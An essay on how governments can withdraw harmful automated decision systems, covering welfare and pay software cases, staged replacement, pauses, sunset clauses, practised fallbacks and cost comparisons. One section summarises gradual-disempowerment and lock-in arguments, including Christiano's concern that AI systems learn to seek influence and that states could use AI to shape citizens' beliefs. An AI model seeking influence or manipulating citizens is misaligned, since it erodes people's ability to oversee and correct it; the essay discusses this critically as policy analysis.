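New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development is at a much earlier stage. Its budget summary, *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes*, sets out a plan to let software start reviews of people's benefits, request information, confirm that they still qualify and, in some cases, stop their payments. The first changes were due in March 2026 and the last by September 2027.

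The ministry projects net operating savings of NZ$157.9 million by 2028/29 for NZ$8.3 million of capital spending, or about NZ$19 for every dollar invested. The summary does not separate savings from lower staff costs and savings from lower benefit payments, so it is unclear how much would come from claimants.

The ministry will automate only simple decisions that follow fixed rules and need no discretion, and it will not use generative AI. Its standard requires human oversight, and a person must review any decision that a claimant challenges. These limits are sensible, but none of them preserves the ministry's ability to return to making decisions without automation.

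The budget relies on savings of NZ$84.2 million a year by 2028/29. A later government that wanted to return these decisions to staff would have to find that money each year as well as hire and train people. This could lock the ministry in even if its code were perfect and it owned all of it.

Control is not locked in yet. The same plan removes automation from decisions on food and dental grants and some repeat applications for a hardship payment, so that staff are more involved. The ministry has kept some control over these processes because it can still put people back into them.

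Whether it will keep enough of those people is disputed. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the union for government workers, warns that the ministry has lost hundreds of staff and can no longer properly monitor its automated decisions. Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, points to thousands of pensioners who missed a winter energy payment and to benefits that the ministry wrongly suspended after a hurried law change. She expects automation with less oversight to cause mistakes on a larger scale.

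The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and by its own account people processed the law change that went wrong. So the examples are weak evidence that software makes more mistakes than staff, but better evidence that the ministry is short of staff. If it can't keep up with its paperwork now, it would struggle to take back thousands of automated decisions later, much as Canada struggled after it cut its pay advisors.

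### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The broadest version of the worry concerns advanced AI and whole societies. An early statement of it is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that AI would be much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they really have. For example, it might help a police force reduce reported crime when people wanted less actual crime. As institutions came to rely on such systems, the measured goals would increasingly set society's direction, and people would find it harder to notice or correct the difference. Christiano also feared that some systems would learn to seek influence, and that society could become so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together.

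The DWP's fraud model already has a mild form of the measurement problem, because it can look accurate by learning officials' prejudices.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that it would be technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years if it were staffed by AI that could do people's intellectual work and had enough power to defeat outside threats. They did not argue that this was likely. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or rebel. An institution staffed by such AI could store an exact copy of its goals, check new systems against that copy and repair any errors.

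Today's old systems stay in place because people have lost track of how they work, which makes them hard to change, and they get less reliable with age. Horizon is therefore a poor model for an institution that preserves its goals perfectly.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI seized power. They claim that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, and any of them can refuse. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, a company or country that keeps using people falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to replace them.

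Citizens then lose their leverage. *Position*, the version Kulveit and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state that is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits and so has little reason to keep its citizens represented. The same state could use AI to shape what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Losses in one area would also spread to others, since those who gained economic power could use it to influence politics and culture. At some point people could no longer win their influence back.

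Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the public as a whole could lose power even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions and did exactly what some agency or company wanted. They also write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this.

### Replies to the argument

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that taxation has much to do with representation. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have depends on what they could do if the government mistreated them. They can vote, strike or rebel, and the government still needs them to work. Mowshowitz expects that need to disappear, so he disputes one step of the argument but accepts much of its conclusion.

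Kulveit and colleagues describe AI weakening an existing connection between institutions and human interests. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether that connection is as strong as they assume. If it is already weaker, their predictions and any remedies based on them need re-examination. The Horizon case supports this reply, because the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters even though it needed them to run its branches.

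Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This gap is serious because a society whose economy and government were failing might be unable to keep paying for data centres and chips, and a large enough scandal might lead voters to demand a halt. Christiano had already given a partial answer in 2019, arguing that a country that slowed down would fall behind others economically and militarily. That answer depends on how fierce the competition is and whether countries can agree to slow down together.

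Elections are probably the best reason for optimism. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that a state can keep serving people whose labour it doesn't need. A supporter of the thesis can reply that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and that AI might eventually do those jobs too.

Present administrative systems provide evidence on some steps of the argument and almost none on others.

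| Step in the argument | Evidence from public administration so far |
|---|---|
| Agencies replace staff with software to save money | Good: Canada's pay system, and New Zealand's plans |
| Agencies lose the knowledge to check or change the software | Good in some agencies: Australia's penalties system, the Dutch VAT system |
| Leaving is slow and expensive even after people know of the harm | Good: Horizon, though its replacement has begun |
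| Courts, legislatures and voters can no longer force a change | Mostly against: SyRI, Robodebt, Boston's timetable |
| Governments stop needing citizens' work and taxes | None |
| AI systems act to keep themselves in place | None from benefits engines, payroll software or risk scores |

The first three steps describe ordinary bureaucratic lock-in, which existed long before advanced AI. They make the larger argument more plausible because they show that an agency can lose practical control while keeping all its legal powers. But a government that replaces benefits clerks with software still depends as much as before on taxpayers and voters. The step from bureaucratic lock-in to a government that depends less on them is still a forecast.

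Courts and voters do not always stop a system quickly. A judge struck down South Africa's grant checks, but the government has kept them running by appealing. Parents in Boston won within weeks, while Robodebt, whose victims were much poorer, took years to end. If people do start to lose control of these systems, those with the least influence will probably lose it first, and national averages could hide this for a long time.

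### Whether AI coding tools make leaving cheaper

AI may also weaken lock-in by making old software easier to replace. Programmers have to find out what a system does before they can rebuild it, and this can take months if the people who wrote it have left. techUK (2026), which represents British technology companies, argues that AI helps most at this stage. AI can work out what a program does from its code, find what depends on it, write missing documentation and compare the old system with the new one. Many of techUK's members sell such tools, but early British results support the claim.

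According to Beyond the Vote, DSIT tried AI coding tools with the environment department, Defra, and reported that the tools did nine months of work in four weeks. Defra's teams then carried on without DSIT's help and started their own programme. DSIT extended the pilots to four more public bodies.

Defra's *AI-Enabled Legacy Modernisation Playbook* describes the method. Staff gather the old code and other material, and AI uses it to draft a description of what the replacement must do. After people review and approve the description, the AI divides the work into separate features and builds them one by one. Some of the problems Defra's teams met were minor. In Defra's *Lessons Learned*, for instance, a coding assistant had trouble reading PowerPoint slides until the team saved them as images.

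In the invented example of the agency that could save £2 million a year, suppose tools halved the cost of switching. The cost after t years would be 4 + t (in £ million) instead of 8 + 2t, so switching would be worth its cost for up to 16 years instead of six. Even the minister who looks only four years ahead could justify switching during the first four years.

AI speeds up a whole project less than it speeds up the coding. If coding takes up a share p of a project and AI does it s times as fast, the project takes 1 − p + p/s of its original time. Suppose replacing a system would take five years, a third of that time is coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The replacement would then take 70% as long, or 3.5 years. If coding were 80% of the work, it would take 1.4 years. The rest of the work is contracts, training, moving records, testing, and deciding what the rules should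 be.

The Post Office spent much of 2025 and 2026 choosing suppliers and agreeing contracts, and faster programming would not have avoided that work. The state savings bank NS&I began a modernisation programme in 2020 and had delivered little of it by 2026. The Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026) attributes this to a lack of the skills needed to run such a programme. AI might supply some of those skills, but someone at the bank would still have to know what to ask for and be able to judge the result.

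Replacement can also mean moving the same program to newer machines, which makes it safer to run but may leave its rules just as hard to change. By November 2025 Defra had moved 137 outdated applications onto supported platforms, according to Think Digital Partners' *Defra ramps up 300 million digital overhaul to tackle legacy IT* (2025). One had been among the government's 25 riskiest IT systems.

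A faithful rebuild can preserve the original harm. If AI had reconstructed Australia's penalties software from its code in 2023, the new version would have kept the unlawful cancellations, because nothing in the code showed that the law had changed. Reviewers would have caught this only by comparing the description with the legislation. Defra's sign-off stage is a good point for this check, if lawyers and caseworkers take part as well as programmers.

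The tools may also replace one dependence with another, because an agency whose staff have never worked on the new code may need the same AI, and the company that supplies it, for every later change. Staff who review a description before the build will understand what the software is supposed to do, but they may not be able to repair it. Before retiring the old system, an agency could test this by having its own programmers make a small change to the rules in the new code without the AI.

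## Proposals for staged withdrawal and tested fallbacks

Faster programming can make it cheaper to leave an old system, but the agency still has to decide how quickly to leave. Several proposals are meant to avoid both a sudden breakdown and a slow loss of control. Many resemble David Collingridge's advice in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

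### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen air pollution from cars. Later generations could see it, but by then so much depended on cars that change had become difficult.

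Collingridge advised making mistakes easier to correct, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if it does little damage before they fix it. He called the cost of the remedy the "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, an option with low fixed costs is safer because abandoning it wastes less money. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that take years to build.

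Canada did nearly the opposite when it put federal pay on one system, Phoenix, and dismissed many of the people who could have corrected its mistakes.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much to spend on it if a new technology's effects are unpredictable. An engineer in 1908, for example, could not have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution. Croy's more modest advice is to develop several options and make sure some are easy to correct.

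This objection is weaker for benefits software, because governments have decades of experience with wrong payments, lost expertise and difficult suppliers. Croy similarly argues that people could predict the effects of the electric car of 1990 much better than those of the first cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that Collingridge's dilemma has proved less disabling than he suggested. Its examples include nuclear power and civil aviation, where engineers built several layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training. But those industries have technically competent operators and wide agreement that an accident would be terrible. Welfare agencies can't count on either. Their errors are also less visible than a plane crash, since someone who wrongly loses two weeks' benefit may not even appeal.

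An agency that replaces a system faces both halves of the dilemma. It knows what harm the old system does but can't easily change it. It doesn't yet know what harm the new system will do, though it could still change it. This is a good reason to run both systems in parallel for a while.

### Replacing one function at a time

The programmer Martin Fowler popularised a method of replacing software in stages, named after the strangler fig, a plant that grows around a tree until the tree dies. In *Original Strangler Fig Application*, he recommends building the new system gradually around the edges of the old one, because switching everything over on a single date is risky.

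Programmers usually start by putting a layer of software between the users and the old system. At first, the layer passes every request to the old system. The programmers then rebuild one function, such as changing an address, and the layer sends requests for that function to the new version. If the new version fails, they can send those requests to the old system again. Once they have replaced every function, they can retire the old system, as Microsoft's *Strangler Fig pattern* describes.

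Programmers replacing a system usually aim to reproduce everything it did. Fowler notes that they often have to copy even its bugs. An agency withdrawing a harmful system needs to leave some functions out, so lawyers and caseworkers should decide what to rebuild before programmers start.

Michigan is replacing its unemployment system in two stages. The old system includes MiDAS, software whose automated fraud assessments the state had already abandoned. The state signed a contract with Deloitte for the replacement in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). In *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025), the agency said it planned to move employers' taxes to the new system in December 2025 and workers' benefits in summer 2026.

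Launching the tax system first makes sense, because a mistake in collecting tax is less likely to leave an unemployed person without money. But the agency's newsletter, *Michigan Employer Advisor* (2026), announced a ten-week delay to the tax launch, to 23 February 2026. The staged launch still interrupted services. The agency closed its online service, offices and phone lines for about four days beforehand and told people to certify their claims early, according to *UIA services, including MIWAM, will be unavailable Feb. 19-22* (2026). After the tax launch, *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026) gave the date for benefits only as "later in 2026".

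A replacement can also stop halfway, as Australia's child support system did. It would be better to begin with very harmful functions that few other services depend on, such as fraud scoring, and finish with the payment engine. Starting with the easiest functions, as agencies are tempted to do, can leave the most harmful ones until last.

### Pausing only the harmful decisions

An agency can often stop the decisions that do harm and leave everything else running. American officials did this with Medicaid in 2023. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled. Enrolment rose from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, according to GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024). From April 2023, states had to check everyone's eligibility and could remove people again.

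Federal rules require states to first try renewing each person's coverage automatically, using data they already have. But 29 states did not always check each member of a household separately. Suppose a mother now earned too much to qualify but her son was still eligible. If the state checked them only as a household, it could not renew either automatically, so it sent the family a form. If nobody returned it, the son lost his coverage too.

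On 30 August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told every state to look for this fault. Three weeks later, 30 states had reported it. CMS required them to stop removing the affected people over missing paperwork unless they could prevent wrongful removals another way, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). States could still enroll people and renew their coverage during the pause.

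GAO later reported slightly lower figures of 29 states, 15 of which CMS had required to pause, and about 420,000 people who had lost coverage. CMS said all of them had regained it by January 2024. This was far quicker than DEWR's ten-month delay in Australia.

But a pause can only start once somebody notices the fault. Many of the faults were older than the pandemic, and CMS had missed them. Officials in Illinois had thought the federal guidance meant checking whole households.

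A pause may also be too narrow. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) pointed out that Texas was not in the count, although it had already removed between 500,000 and 750,000 children from coverage. Texas was barely renewing anyone automatically. Some of the children removed may no longer have qualified, but CMS later found that other software errors in Texas had removed about 100,000 eligible people. In some cases the system had not processed forms that people had returned.

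CMS's formal process for ordering a pause was slower than its letter. Under a rule that CMS (2023) issued in December, it first had to ask a state for a plan to correct the problem. CMS could suspend "some or all" removals for paperwork reasons and impose fines of up to $100,000 a day only if the state failed to submit the plan or carry it out. The power covered only what states did up to June 2024, and some states were still relying on temporary fixes in April 2024.

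Pausing an automated system can cause new faults. GAO reports that some states had used manual overrides to stop their software from removing people during the pandemic. After removals resumed, those overrides prevented automatic renewals for some people who should have received them. An agency that pauses a system this way needs to record every override and test what happens when it lifts them.

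### Expiry dates

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, sets a date on which a law is due to end. The law may end automatically, or the legislature may vote on whether it continues, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) explain in a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy. Governments used these clauses heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic so that restrictions would not outlast the emergency.

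In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás examines whether temporary laws undermine legal certainty, and suggests that some short-term uncertainty may be necessary for the law to keep up with society, which makes it more certain in the long run. The argument is about laws in general, but a legislature could apply it to automated decision systems, which at present usually continue unless somebody manages to stop them. It could authorise a system for, say, three years, after which the system would lose its authority unless legislators voted to renew it.

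America's organ network has used a small version of this for the new weights in its lung score.

An expiry date puts little pressure on a government if letting the law lapse would also stop people's payments. South Africa's Constitutional Court faced this problem with the unlawful contract for paying grants. A legislature can avoid it by letting only the power to refuse, reduce or cancel payments by software expire, while keeping the power to make payments. If the date passes without a vote, the government may overpay some people, but nobody loses their income.

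Legislators may also have too little evidence when the date arrives. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), Ranchordás argues that governments often design temporary rules so badly that the results have little validity. For example, if an agency introduces a fraud model everywhere just as a recession begins, nobody can tell whether the model or the recession changed the number of fraudulent claims. Introducing it first in randomly chosen offices would let legislators compare offices with and without the model.

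### Fallbacks that staff have practised

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already requires departments to have recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a higher-impact system is unavailable. For the highest-impact systems, departments must also give staff recurring training and be able to verify that they completed it. The plans are meant for outages, but a plan that works in an outage would also help an agency switch the system off on purpose.

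A fallback plan may go untested, as the one for Phoenix did, but American states had to use theirs. New York wrongly dropped around 70,000 people from Medicaid in three months because of automation problems. Its Medicaid director said staff would check household members by hand until contractors could fix the software early the next year, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people after computer errors*.

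Some states used a simpler method that needed fewer staff. Four of the six states whose officials GAO interviewed had permission to renew certain people with little or no income using the income recorded at their last eligibility check, if current databases returned no data. A benefits agency could similarly repeat last month's payment during an outage and correct it afterwards. This would cost little, but it wouldn't help new applicants, and errors would grow during a long outage.

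Staff also lose the ability to do the work by hand. Some state officials told GAO that many staff checking eligibility in 2023 had never done it before, although the ban on removals had lasted only three years. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* describes a similar loss of expertise among European caseworkers.

An agency can maintain these skills by having staff decide some real cases without the software. Suppose an office handles 60,000 claims a month and an official can process 200 by hand. The office would need 300 officials to replace the software completely. If it kept only 45, they could handle 9,000 claims, perhaps the new and urgent ones, while everyone else received the same payment as last month.

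If each of the 45 spent one working day in 20 on manual cases, they would decide 450 a month. Choosing those cases at random would also let the office compare their decisions with the software's. If the two disagreed in 5% of the sample, the disagreement rate for all claims would probably be between 3% and 7%. Senior staff would then have to investigate which decisions were right.

This kind of fallback is an obvious target for budget cuts, because the savings that justified the software often came from employing fewer people. A practice session can also give false confidence if staff still use the software's database, which might be unavailable in a real emergency.

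### Public registers and an algorithm ombudsman

People can't challenge a system they don't know about. In recommendations developed with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, AUTO-WELF proposes a European register of the algorithms that public bodies use, backed by a legal duty to document them. The register would include simple systems that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover and systems that only assist caseworkers.

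The Netherlands already has a public register of automated systems. In Britain, the charity Public Law Project keeps an unofficial one. It listed 55 systems in 2024, according to Anna Dent's briefing *Automating public services: A careful approach* (2024), and only one counted as highly transparent. Public bodies often refused to release details, saying this would help people commit fraud. One council could not find out why its own software rated some people as high risk, because the supplier treated the reasons as confidential.

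A register would be more useful for planning a withdrawal if it also listed what depends on each system, what the fallback is, and when staff last tested the fallback. Such a list would have helped South Korea's government after its data-centre fire.

AUTO-WELF also proposes an algorithm ombudsman in each EU country to represent the public and safeguard people's rights. The proposal does not specify whether the ombudsman could order an agency to stop. This matters because Australia's existing general ombudsman investigated the welfare penalties thoroughly but had to rely mainly on recommendations. Dent calls for "real powers to make changes" to harmful systems. The power to order a short pause during an investigation would be one, and a court could review the order if the agency objected.

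### The value of keeping a choice open

Retaining staff and running two systems costs money, and an agency may never need either. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why such spending can still be worthwhile in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wilderness that a developer wants to build on. Building destroys the wilderness for good, but people who wait can still build later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has extra value because they can use what they learn.

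Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, can't undo the step, and have a chance to learn more.

Dismissing the last people who can do the work by hand and deleting the old system's records both fit this description well. An agency should usually put off such steps until it knows the new arrangement works.

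But the argument does not always favour delay. The OECD notes that both options may be irreversible, and someone evicted after a wrongly cancelled payment can't get the lost months back. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) also points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever people decided. An agency, however, often learns what depends on a system only by changing something. Staff may learn more by disconnecting one link for a weekend than by waiting another year, provided they can reconnect it.

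### Comparing the costs of leaving

An invented example shows when staging is worthwhile. Suppose a system does 12 units of harm a year, with harm and spending measured in the same units. Switching it off immediately has a 10% chance of causing a breakdown with a loss of 500 units, which makes the expected loss 50 units. Keeping it for ten years does 120 units of harm.

Alternatively, the agency could withdraw the system over two years. The system would do 24 more units of harm, and a fallback would cost 15. The fallback would reduce the chance of a breakdown to 2%, which has an expected harm of 10, bringing the total to 49.

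| Option | Continuing harm | Fallback | Expected cost of a breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off immediately | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep for ten years | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Withdraw over two years | 24 | 15 | 10 | 49 |
| Withdraw over four years | 48 | 15 | 10 | 73 |
| Two years, but the fallback doesn't work | 24 | 15 | 50 | 89 |
| Two years, with most harmful decisions paused | 6 | 15 | 10 | 31 |

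The two-year withdrawal is better than immediate removal by only one unit, far too little to choose between them given how rough such estimates are. Immediate removal would be better if its chance of a breakdown were below 9.8%, because 9.8% of 500 is 49. Each year of delay in the withdrawal raises that threshold by 2.4 percentage points, so it would be 14.6% if the withdrawal took four years.

The changes in the last two rows make a bigger difference. A fallback that exists only on paper makes staging much worse than switching the system off. Pausing most of the harmful decisions, so that the system does 3 units of harm a year instead of 12, makes staging clearly better unless the chance of a breakdown is below 6.2%.

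The agency can use the same numbers to estimate the value of investigating the risk before it acts. Suppose the 10% chance of a breakdown is only an average, and the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The agency could spend a year finding out which, adding 12 units of harm. If the chance is 2%, it then switches the system off immediately, with an expected harm of 10 units. If the chance is 18%, it starts the two-year withdrawal, with an expected harm of 49. The average total is 12 + 5 + 24.5 = 41.5 units, 7.5 fewer than if the agency starts the withdrawal without investigating. But if the investigation takes more than about 20 months, the extra harm exceeds the benefit of knowing.

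These sums leave out the risk that an old system will break down by itself if it is kept. They also treat harm to different people as interchangeable. A breakdown might hurt all of the service's users for a few days, while the continuing harm might fall on the same few thousand people every month. If a government counted the continuing harm double for that reason, the total for the two-year withdrawal would be 73 units, the same as the four-year total now.

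### Preventing endless delay

People who want a system dismantled have good reason to distrust a promise to withdraw it in stages. Identifiable people keep losing money while the agency prepares, and those it claims to be protecting from a breakdown may never have been in danger. The Post Office repeatedly extended its Horizon contract, and Australia never finished replacing its child support software. A badly designed plan could let an agency delay for years with few consequences for itself.

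The best answer is to make the agency bear more of the burden of delay. Before building anything, it could pause the decisions that take money or care away from people. The fallback might still take four years, but the total in the example above would be 37 units instead of 73. This also makes a staged withdrawal easier to defend to the people the system has harmed.

But a pause reduces the pressure to finish the withdrawal, and an agency may later restart the system, as Australia has been doing in stages. The law could therefore set a date when the agency permanently loses the power to make these decisions by software. The legislature could extend that date only by a public vote, after the agency had published its error rates and the results of its fallback tests.

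The deadline should not apply to payments or to the fallback. Canada in effect did the reverse with its Phoenix pay system by setting a fixed date for its experienced pay staff to leave. If the agency misses the deadline, it should have to keep paying people but lose its power to penalise them by software.

Some deadlines could depend on events instead of dates. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. A clause that applies "when the system becomes unfair" would lead to years of argument. A much clearer clause would stop automated penalties if an outside auditor found errors in more than 5% of a random sample in two successive quarters. Requiring two bad results makes a false alarm less likely, since a system with an error rate of exactly 5% would exceed the limit in about half of all samples by chance.

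Missed preparations could have the same effect. For example, automated penalties could stop if staff had not successfully tested the fallback within a year. The agency's own opinion should not decide whether either trigger applies. Existing legal duties to stop a dangerous system are weaker because they rely on that opinion. The law should also say that a pause continues during an appeal, unlike the order against South Africa's grant checks.

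Fines are a weaker tool. The most CMS could fine an agency is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, but taxpayers provide the money and the agency might cut services to pay it. Paying the people affected for each month of delay would at least send the money to those harmed.

An agency can probably switch off at once any system that nobody's payments depend on, such as the DWP's Advances Model. The arguments for staged removal don't apply to such systems.
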